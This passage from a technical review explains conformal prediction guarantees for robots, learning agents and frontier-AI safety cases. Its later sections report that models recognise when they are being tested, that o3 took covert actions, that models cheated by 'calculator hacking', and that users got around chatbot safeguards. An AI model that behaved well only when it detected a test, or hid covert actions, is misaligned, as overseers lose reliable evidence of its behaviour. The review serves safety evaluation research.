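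The robot's actions also determine what it sees next, which could break exchangeability. The calibration tasks therefore contain the situations that arise when every earlier step was right. A deployed robot meets the same kinds of situations until a prediction set first omits the right step. At that point the task has already failed, so later steps can't affect the guarantee.

### Success and help rates

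Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots, using the language model PaLM 2. One robot sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. The other worked in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a method that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a fixed total. They tuned this total to give the same share of correct plans as KnowNo.

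| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Fixed total | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Fixed total | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee covers only the plan. The help rates are high partly because many instructions were deliberately ambiguous. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, 87% of plans were still correct, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks. A weaker model therefore takes more of the person's time, but the success rate stays on target.

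Later work tries to improve the confidence measure so that the robot asks for help less often. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each step is feasible. For example, if the model gives some probability to putting the bowl in a locked cupboard, a feasibility check can rule that out. Using this combined measure in KnowNo would change only the score, so the guarantee would still hold after recalibration.

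### Warnings calibrated on 30 examples

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to systems that warn a driver when another car is about to come too close. A program forecasts the other cars' positions, and the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one. Calibration uses only past situations that became dangerous, just as a separate threshold for each disease is calibrated only on patients who had it. The guarantee limits the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous situations that get no warning.

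With 30 dangerous examples and a limit of 5%, $k = \lceil 31 \times 0.95 \rceil = 30$, so the threshold is the largest of the 30 predicted distances. If the largest is 14 metres, the system warns whenever it predicts a distance of 14 metres or less. The probability that the system fails to warn of a new dangerous situation is at most 1/31, or about 3.2%.

That figure is an average over calibration sets. If the examples are independent, the deployed system has a 21% chance ($0.95^{30}$) of having a false-negative rate above 5%. Luo and colleagues accept that 30 successes can't prove a rate below 5% with high confidence. They argue that the average is enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one such situation, but may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. An unlucky calibration set would give all the company's cars the same bad threshold.

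They estimate that a guarantee for the system in use needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the false-negative rate. With Hoeffding's inequality, that is about 600 dangerous examples for a 5% limit and 95% confidence. This is too pessimistic, since 59 are enough under the formula given earlier for a stricter threshold ($0.95^{59}$ is just below 5%). The stronger guarantee therefore takes about twice as many examples, rather than the twenty times as many that their estimate implies.

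Fewer examples mean more false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that with $T$ dangerous examples, any system that uses only the ranking of the scores must give false alarms in at least $1-(1+T)\epsilon$ of safe situations. With nine examples and a limit $\epsilon$ of 5%, that is at least half. With about 50 examples, the false alarm rate was below 1% in many of their tests. Missed warnings were not highly correlated on two sets of real driving data.

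### Safety margins for moving robots

A robot that plans its own path can use the threshold as a safety margin. Suppose it has to cross a hall where somebody is walking, and a program predicts the person's position at each of the next ten moments. The score for a past walk is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions over the ten moments. If the threshold is 0.4 metres at an error level of 0.1, the robot chooses a path that stays at least 0.4 metres, plus an allowance for the size of the robot and the person, from every predicted position. On at least 90% of walks, the person stays within 0.4 metres of the predicted position at all ten moments. Ren and colleagues note that some earlier planning methods had guarantees that held only on average over the moments, while others added up a separate error level for each moment and were too cautious.

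The guarantee assumes that people walk as they did in the calibration data. But people may step aside for a robot or stop to look at it, so changing the robot's path can change how they walk.

The same problem arises when the margin protects against errors in a learned model of the robot itself. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that limit how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe region. The margin determines how the controller acts and therefore where the system goes, which determines how large the model's errors are.

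In their example, a position must stay above zero, but the learned model reverses the effect of the control. During calibration, a controller applies a constant push of −0.3. The model predicts that this will lower the position, but it actually raises it, so every run is safe. The model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of these runs. A new controller then uses 1.34 as its margin and pushes hard in the positive direction, because the model predicts that this will raise the position. The push lowers it instead, so every run leaves the safe region, and the model's error exceeds the margin every time. The reversed model is an extreme case, but it shows that a margin calibrated under one controller can fail to provide any protection under another.

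Their remedy is to change the controller gradually, in episodes. Each episode runs the current controller, with margin $r$, and computes a new threshold $q$ from the observed errors. The next margin must satisfy

$$r_{\text{next}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{next}} - r|,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how much the model's error can grow when the margin changes by one unit. If $r = 1$, $q = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 0.25$, the next margin is 0.68 instead of 0.6. The extra 0.08 covers the effect of changing the controller, just as the raised threshold in an earlier section covered the effect of an attack. With probability $1-\delta$ over the calibration runs, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of runs in the next episode are then safe. For 90% safe runs and 95% confidence, this takes at least 150 calibration runs per episode.

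This guarantee isn't distribution-free, because $\kappa$ depends on how sharply the real system can respond to the controls. The user has to know or estimate this sensitivity, and the theoretical value of $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of a run. The simple update rule requires $\kappa < 1$, and the proof that the margin settles close to a stable value requires $\kappa < 1/3$.

### Conformal policy control

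An agent that learns from experience can change more than a single margin. Its changes affect the data it collects next, which in turn affect its later changes. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift. Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a new distribution if the user knows the likelihood ratio. That ratio is often available here because the agent's own action probabilities determine it.

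Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far an agent may depart from a policy that is already safe enough. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The method starts with data from a safe policy and a new policy that should perform better but whose risk is unknown. It caps the ratio between them at a number $\beta$:

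$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \ \propto\ \min\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\}.$$

A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy.

To calibrate the cap, the method gives each past action the weight $w_i = \pi_\beta(A_i \mid X_i)/\pi_{\text{safe}}(A_i \mid X_i)$. If losses are between 0 and $B$, a cap passes when

$$\frac{w_1 L_1 + \dots + w_n L_n + w_{\max} B}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + w_{\max}} \le \alpha.$$

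The last term in the numerator accounts for the worst case, in which the next action has the largest possible weight and loss. The risk may rise and fall as $\beta$ grows, so the search starts at the smallest cap and stops at the first one that fails.

Suppose a kitchen robot can carry cups slowly, at normal speed or fast. Its safe policy picks these speeds 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and a new policy picks them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. In 1,000 trips under the safe policy, the robot spilled something on 8 of 800 slow trips, 6 of 150 normal ones and 10 of 50 fast ones.

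| Cap $\beta$ | Slow | Normal | Fast | Weighted risk, with the worst-case term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (safe policy) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 9.4% |
| 12 (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 14.3% |

If the owner accepts spills on 8% of trips, the method picks a cap of 2.

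The robot can follow the capped policy by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}/\pi_{\text{new}}\}$; otherwise, it draws again. With a cap of 2, it accepts every slow or normal trip but only one in six fast ones, and needs two draws on average. This method is useful for language models because adding up the capped probabilities of all possible texts is infeasible.

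The expected loss is at most $\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ measures the relative change in the cap when one calibration example replaces another. If that change averages 1%, the robot's limit rises from 8% to about 8.9%.

#### Assumptions

The safe policy's true risk must be at most $\alpha$, and the user has to know this from past experience. The user also needs the action probabilities of both policies. The mix of situations and the consequences of each action must stay the same. If the owner buys taller cups, for example, the old spill rates no longer apply. The loss must have a known upper limit.

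The cap also prevents the agent from taking any action to which the safe policy gives zero probability. This protects against untested actions, but it also rules out any that would be useful.

The guarantee applies to the average loss per action. If each action has a 1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others, a task with 100 actions involves some harm 63% of the time. To limit harm over a whole task, the user has to assign the task a single loss, as KnowNo does by scoring the worst step. This requires calibration data from many complete tasks.

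#### Three experiments

The first experiment, on medical question answering, tests a related method for losses that rise and fall, rather than the capped policy. This method selects the least strict threshold that passes along with every stricter one. Prinster and colleagues filtered claims from GPT-3.5 answers and defined the loss as the share of kept claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits, this share stayed at or below every target. The method kept at least as many true claims as learn-then-test, and often many more. Its theorem requires each loss to change smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever the filter drops a claim. Unless the share is smoothed first, the theorem does not apply, and the evidence that the method works here is experimental.

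The second experiment used the capped policy to choose which records to train a model on next, with data about robot arms, airfoils and healthcare use. An artificial rule made some records infeasible, and the policy kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% target. On some datasets, the model was also more accurate than without the cap.

In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a limit on how often proposals could break the problem's rules, more than 80% soon did. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Breaking a rule in a simulation only wastes an attempt, so these experiments don't show how well the method works at the very low error levels that dangerous actions would require.

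### Keeping the risk low in every round

When an agent has used several policies, the exact weights depend on every order in which its past actions could have occurred. There are far too many orders to compute over, so Prinster and colleagues treat the past actions as draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. Their theorem assumes exact weights, so it doesn't cover this approximation. The theorem also controls only the average risk over calibration sets.

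*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limitations. Its method approximates the weights with a table that has a row for each policy and a column for each past action. Each entry starts as the probability that the row's policy gives to the column's action. The method then rescales the rows and columns repeatedly until each sums to one, and the last row gives the weights for the new policy.

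The method then uses simulation to estimate how much any candidate policy's risk might be underestimated, and adds this margin to every estimate. If the limit is 10% and the margin is 3 percentage points, only policies with an estimated risk of at most 7% qualify. As with learn-then-test, the agent may choose the best-performing policy that qualifies. If none does, it returns to a safe policy.

In tests on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions for a language model, the method met its targets and had the lowest risk of those compared. The language model test involved no feedback, because the model went through a fixed sequence of versions and its answers did not influence later training. Guo and colleagues also repeated the medical question-answering test with 1,000 random splits. The earlier method was less cautious than theirs but did not keep the risk below the target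 with high probability, which it was not designed to do.

The new guarantee is asymptotic. The probability of exceeding the risk limit approaches at most $\delta$ as the number of rounds grows, but the theorem gives no bound for the first rounds, when the agent has the least data.

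## Using the guarantees in safety claims about advanced AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) may have to make this argument without understanding how their models work. Most of the evidence comes from tests, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding no failures in tests does not quantify the risk. It points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months.

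Conformal methods give a numerical guarantee from a finite calibration set, even for a model whose internals nobody understands. The argument for that guarantee is more explicit than most arguments about large neural networks. Its main assumption, exchangeability, can be stated in one line, so a critic can say exactly which premise is wrong, and a developer can collect evidence about it.

### Conformal Arbitrage

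*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies conformal risk control to the conflict between helpfulness and safety. A Primary model scores the possible replies for helpfulness, and the system keeps every reply that scores within $\lambda$ of the best. If only one remains, the system uses it. Otherwise a more cautious Guardian, which can be another model or a person, picks one. The loss is the Guardian's highest score among all the replies minus its highest score among those kept. Raising $\lambda$ keeps more replies, so the loss can only fall or stay the same, as conformal risk control requires.

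They tested this on 3,552 prompts, each with two replies. Annotators had judged one reply more helpful and the other safer. Each reply also had a severity label from 0 (harmless) to 3. The Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity. The loss in the table is the chosen reply's severity minus the lower of the two severities, averaged over 30 random splits with 500 calibration prompts each.

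| Limit on the average loss | More helpful reply chosen | Average loss | Prompts passed to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Primary alone) | 52% | 0.68 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.48 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.25 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.08 | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 16% | 0 | 100% |

At a limit of 0.3, the system chose the more helpful reply 3.7 percentage points more often than random routing with the same average loss. (This loss can reach 3, so the correction in the calibration rule should be $3/(n+1)$ instead of the paper's $1/(n+1)$, but with 500 prompts the difference is only 0.004.)

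The guarantee limits how much accuracy the user loses compared with using the Guardian alone. In a second experiment, on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the small model GPT-4.1 nano was right 56% of the time and its Guardian, GPT-4.1, 83%. With a permitted loss of 10 points, the two models together were right 77% of the time at about two thirds of the Guardian's cost. The guarantee does not cover the 17% of questions that the Guardian got wrong. Overman and Bayati tested only tasks with a fixed list of options, and free text would need its own loss function.

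### A claim about one prompt in 10,000

Suppose a company wants to claim that its chatbot's harmful outputs occur on at most one prompt in 10,000:

$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{the output for prompt } n+1 \text{ is harmful}\} \le 0.0001.$$

The chatbot has a filter that withholds answers above some level of estimated risk. The company labels the outputs for $n$ prompts and uses conformal risk control to set the cut-off. Its argument then has four premises: there are enough calibration cases, the loss measures what matters, the labels are right, and future cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

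#### Sample sizes for rare harms

Conformal risk control calculates its bound as if the new case were a failure. Even if no calibration output is harmful, the company needs $1/(n+1) \le 0.0001$, so $n$, the number of calibration cases, must be at least 9,999. With fewer cases, the method can only choose the setting that withholds every answer.

This guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and the company will probably calibrate once. A filter with a harm rate of exactly one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 9,999 cases without a failure, and a filter twice as bad has a 14% chance. For 95% confidence in the filter actually in use, the company needs

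$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge 29{,}956.$$

| Claimed harm rate | Risk control, no failures | 95% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The same arithmetic applies to an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, who write that a million safe miles would show that a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles safely 37% of the time, so 95% confidence requires about three million safe miles.

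Splitting the claim into two rates can reduce the number of test cases needed. If at most 1% of prompts ask for something harmful, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer to at most 1% of those, harmful requests lead to at most one harmful output per 10,000 prompts. The company can test the second rate on about 300 harmful requests collected separately. But these must be exchangeable with the harmful requests real users make, and harm from innocent requests needs its own limit.

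Dalrymple and colleagues describe another way to split a claim. If two safeguards each fail on one case in 100, they fail together on one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but on one in 100 if they miss the same cases. To show that the second safeguard catches 99% of what the first one misses, the company needs about 300 cases that the first one missed. At a miss rate of 1%, finding them takes about 30,000 cases, so checking for independence takes about as many cases as testing the two safeguards together would.

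Claims about an agent's individual steps don't establish a claim about the whole task, as the section on robots explained. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can be calibrated at every step but not for the task as a whole. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, averaging over all stages could hide overconfidence late in a task.

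#### Severity

If every harmful output has a loss of 1, an insult counts as much as working instructions for a weapon. Giving the insult a loss of 0.001 doesn't solve the problem, because a guarantee that the average loss is at most 0.0001 still allows either an insult on every tenth prompt or weapon instructions on one prompt in 10,000.

The minimum sample size also grows with the largest possible loss. If that loss is $B$, limiting the average loss to $\alpha$ requires $n \ge B/\alpha - 1$ cases. Suppose a company measures harm in insults and counts a catastrophe as a million insults. To limit the average harm to a tenth of an insult per prompt, it needs at least 9,999,999 cases. The method doesn't apply if the loss has no known upper limit.

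A better solution is to set a separate limit for each level of severity. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar, a societal risk curve that sets how many events of each size society will accept per year. But the worst harms then get the lowest limits and need the most data. For these harms, a developer can instead argue that the system is unable to cause them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines such an "inability" argument for cyberattacks.

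#### Outputs that people cannot check

Suppose the chatbot writes long computer programs, and one in 1,000 contains a security flaw too subtle for the reviewers to find. The reviewers label all the calibration outputs "harmless", and the company certifies a rate at least ten times too low. Adding more calibration cases would make the certificate look stronger but not more accurate.

Automated judges make large samples practical, but their errors matter more when harm is rare. If a judge misses 80% of harmful outputs, the true rate is five times the measured one. The company can estimate the share missed by giving the judge outputs with known flaws. If the judge catches all of about 300 such outputs, that is enough to show that it misses at most 1% of that kind. This test works only for flaws that experts know how to make, so it provides no evidence about kinds of harm that nobody has recognised,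 which are the main worry with systems that outperform their reviewers. The safety claim is better supported when outputs can be checked without relying on a reader's opinion, as with a formal proof that a computer can check.

#### New versions and users who adapt

A new version of a chatbot breaks exchangeability even if the prompts stay the same. Conformal policy control, a method from Prinster and colleagues, can limit how far the new version departs from a safe one, as long as the environment doesn't change.

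The more general remedy is to recalibrate before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to do this at OpenAI. They take recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. If users bring similar requests to both models, these replies should resemble those the new model will give after release.

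For three releases of GPT-5 models, the forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at 35.2 after release. A claim that the rate was at most one in 10,000 would have passed easily before release, but the later rate was 3.5 times that limit. Williams and colleagues attribute only a small part of their large errors to changes in what users asked. They trace most of them to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved, so better simulation might remove those errors. But the same AI graders labelled the replies before and after release, so a good forecast doesn't show that the graders recognise every harm.

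Users who look for weaknesses are harder to simulate. If one prompt in 10,000 comes from somebody who has found a reliable way around the filter, those prompts alone use up the whole error allowance of 0.0001. Prediction sets built for the worst case can allow for only a small shift, because they subtract the possible shift from the error level. Allowing for a shift of 0.00005 in total-variation distance halves the error level and raises the minimum calibration set to 19,999 examples.

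Monitoring can reveal such a change, but slowly. Suppose experts check a random 1,000 outputs a day, and the harm rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. They will find about one harmful output a day, so it may take several days before they can be confident that the rate has risen. That delay is acceptable if a filter is letting through insults, but not if it is letting through outputs that cause irreversible harm.

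#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to one real prompt in 100 but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every calibration prompt as a test, the measured rate is zero however many prompts the company uses. If it recognises 80% of them, the measured rate is a fifth of the true one. Reweighting the calibration data can't correct the first case, because none of the data show how the model behaves in deployment.

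In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a widely cited measurement from part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the share of samples in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, reports that reasoning about graders and oversight, a broader category, also increased in more recent training runs.

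Later results are consistent with this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The chance that a model gave a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% during training.

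A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better. In several of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, misbehaviour stayed common even as the model reasoned more about being graded. But this recognition can make good results hard to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of this training phase and release, while reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for the intended reasons or has stopped writing down its other reasons. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its work with Apollo Research, which reduced covert actions by o3 from 13% to 0.4%, still 40 times the rate in the company's claim.

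Using real conversations is the best available way to make a test hard for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the simulated deployment as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Models may still be able to tell the simulation from real use, since the earlier replies in each conversation come from another model. Li and colleagues found that even after they regenerated up to nine of a transcript's last messages, the model behind the transcript still affected whether it looked real.

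### Statistical guarantees or proofs about a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that highly capable systems need a different kind of guarantee. It has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a self-driving car, the verifier might prove that no permitted manoeuvre leads to a collision as long as other drivers stay within stated limits.

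Their objection to tests also applies to conformal calibration. Both assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, and that assumption fails when conditions drift or a system detects the test. A proof that covers every possible output doesn't depend on whether the system behaved well during calibration. Still, their definition admits upper bounds on the probability of harm as well as proofs, and they accept empirical evidence in a safety case. But they require a model of outcomes, which a conformal guarantee lacks.

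The world model can also be wrong. In their example, if it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%. If the evidence for $\epsilon$ comes from past observations, the same problems of sample size and exchangeability apply.

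Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is true, but the assumption behind conformal prediction is explicit too. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible, but this wouldn't show that people could check such a model.

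The two approaches can also work together, with statistical methods used to estimate the error in a learned world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that can also be formally analyzed, and cites work that measures their error. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expresses hope that quantitative bounds could one day give assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

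Until then, a safety case has to combine a statistical result with doubts about its premises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* discusses how to derive confidence in an argument's main claim from confidence in its parts. Suppose the company has 95% confidence in its sampling, 90% in its labels and 80% in exchangeability. In the worst case the doubts add up to 35%, leaving 65% confidence in the claim. Increasing the calibration set from 30,000 to 46,000 failure-free cases would raise confidence in the sampling to 99%, but confidence in the claim only to 69%. The company would gain more from better evidence about exchangeability.

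### What developers and regulators ask for

Developers' published policies mostly describe procedures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies typically plan evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and that they intend to explore oversight by third parties or boards. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework covers the assessment and reduction of catastrophic and systemic risks from models in external use and, in some cases, internal use, where the concern is a model that circumvents oversight.

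A certified error rate could be one piece of evidence in such an assessment, but whether it belongs in a formal safety case is disputed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, cites a proposal that transparency rules should focus on risk reports instead. Li and colleagues want developers to report evaluation awareness beside every safety result, so that readers can judge how far a test predicts behaviour in deployment. The demand for uncertainty estimates is more direct in medicine. Kladny and colleagues note that FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for healthcare AI, explicitly requires models to provide calibrated uncertainty with their outputs.
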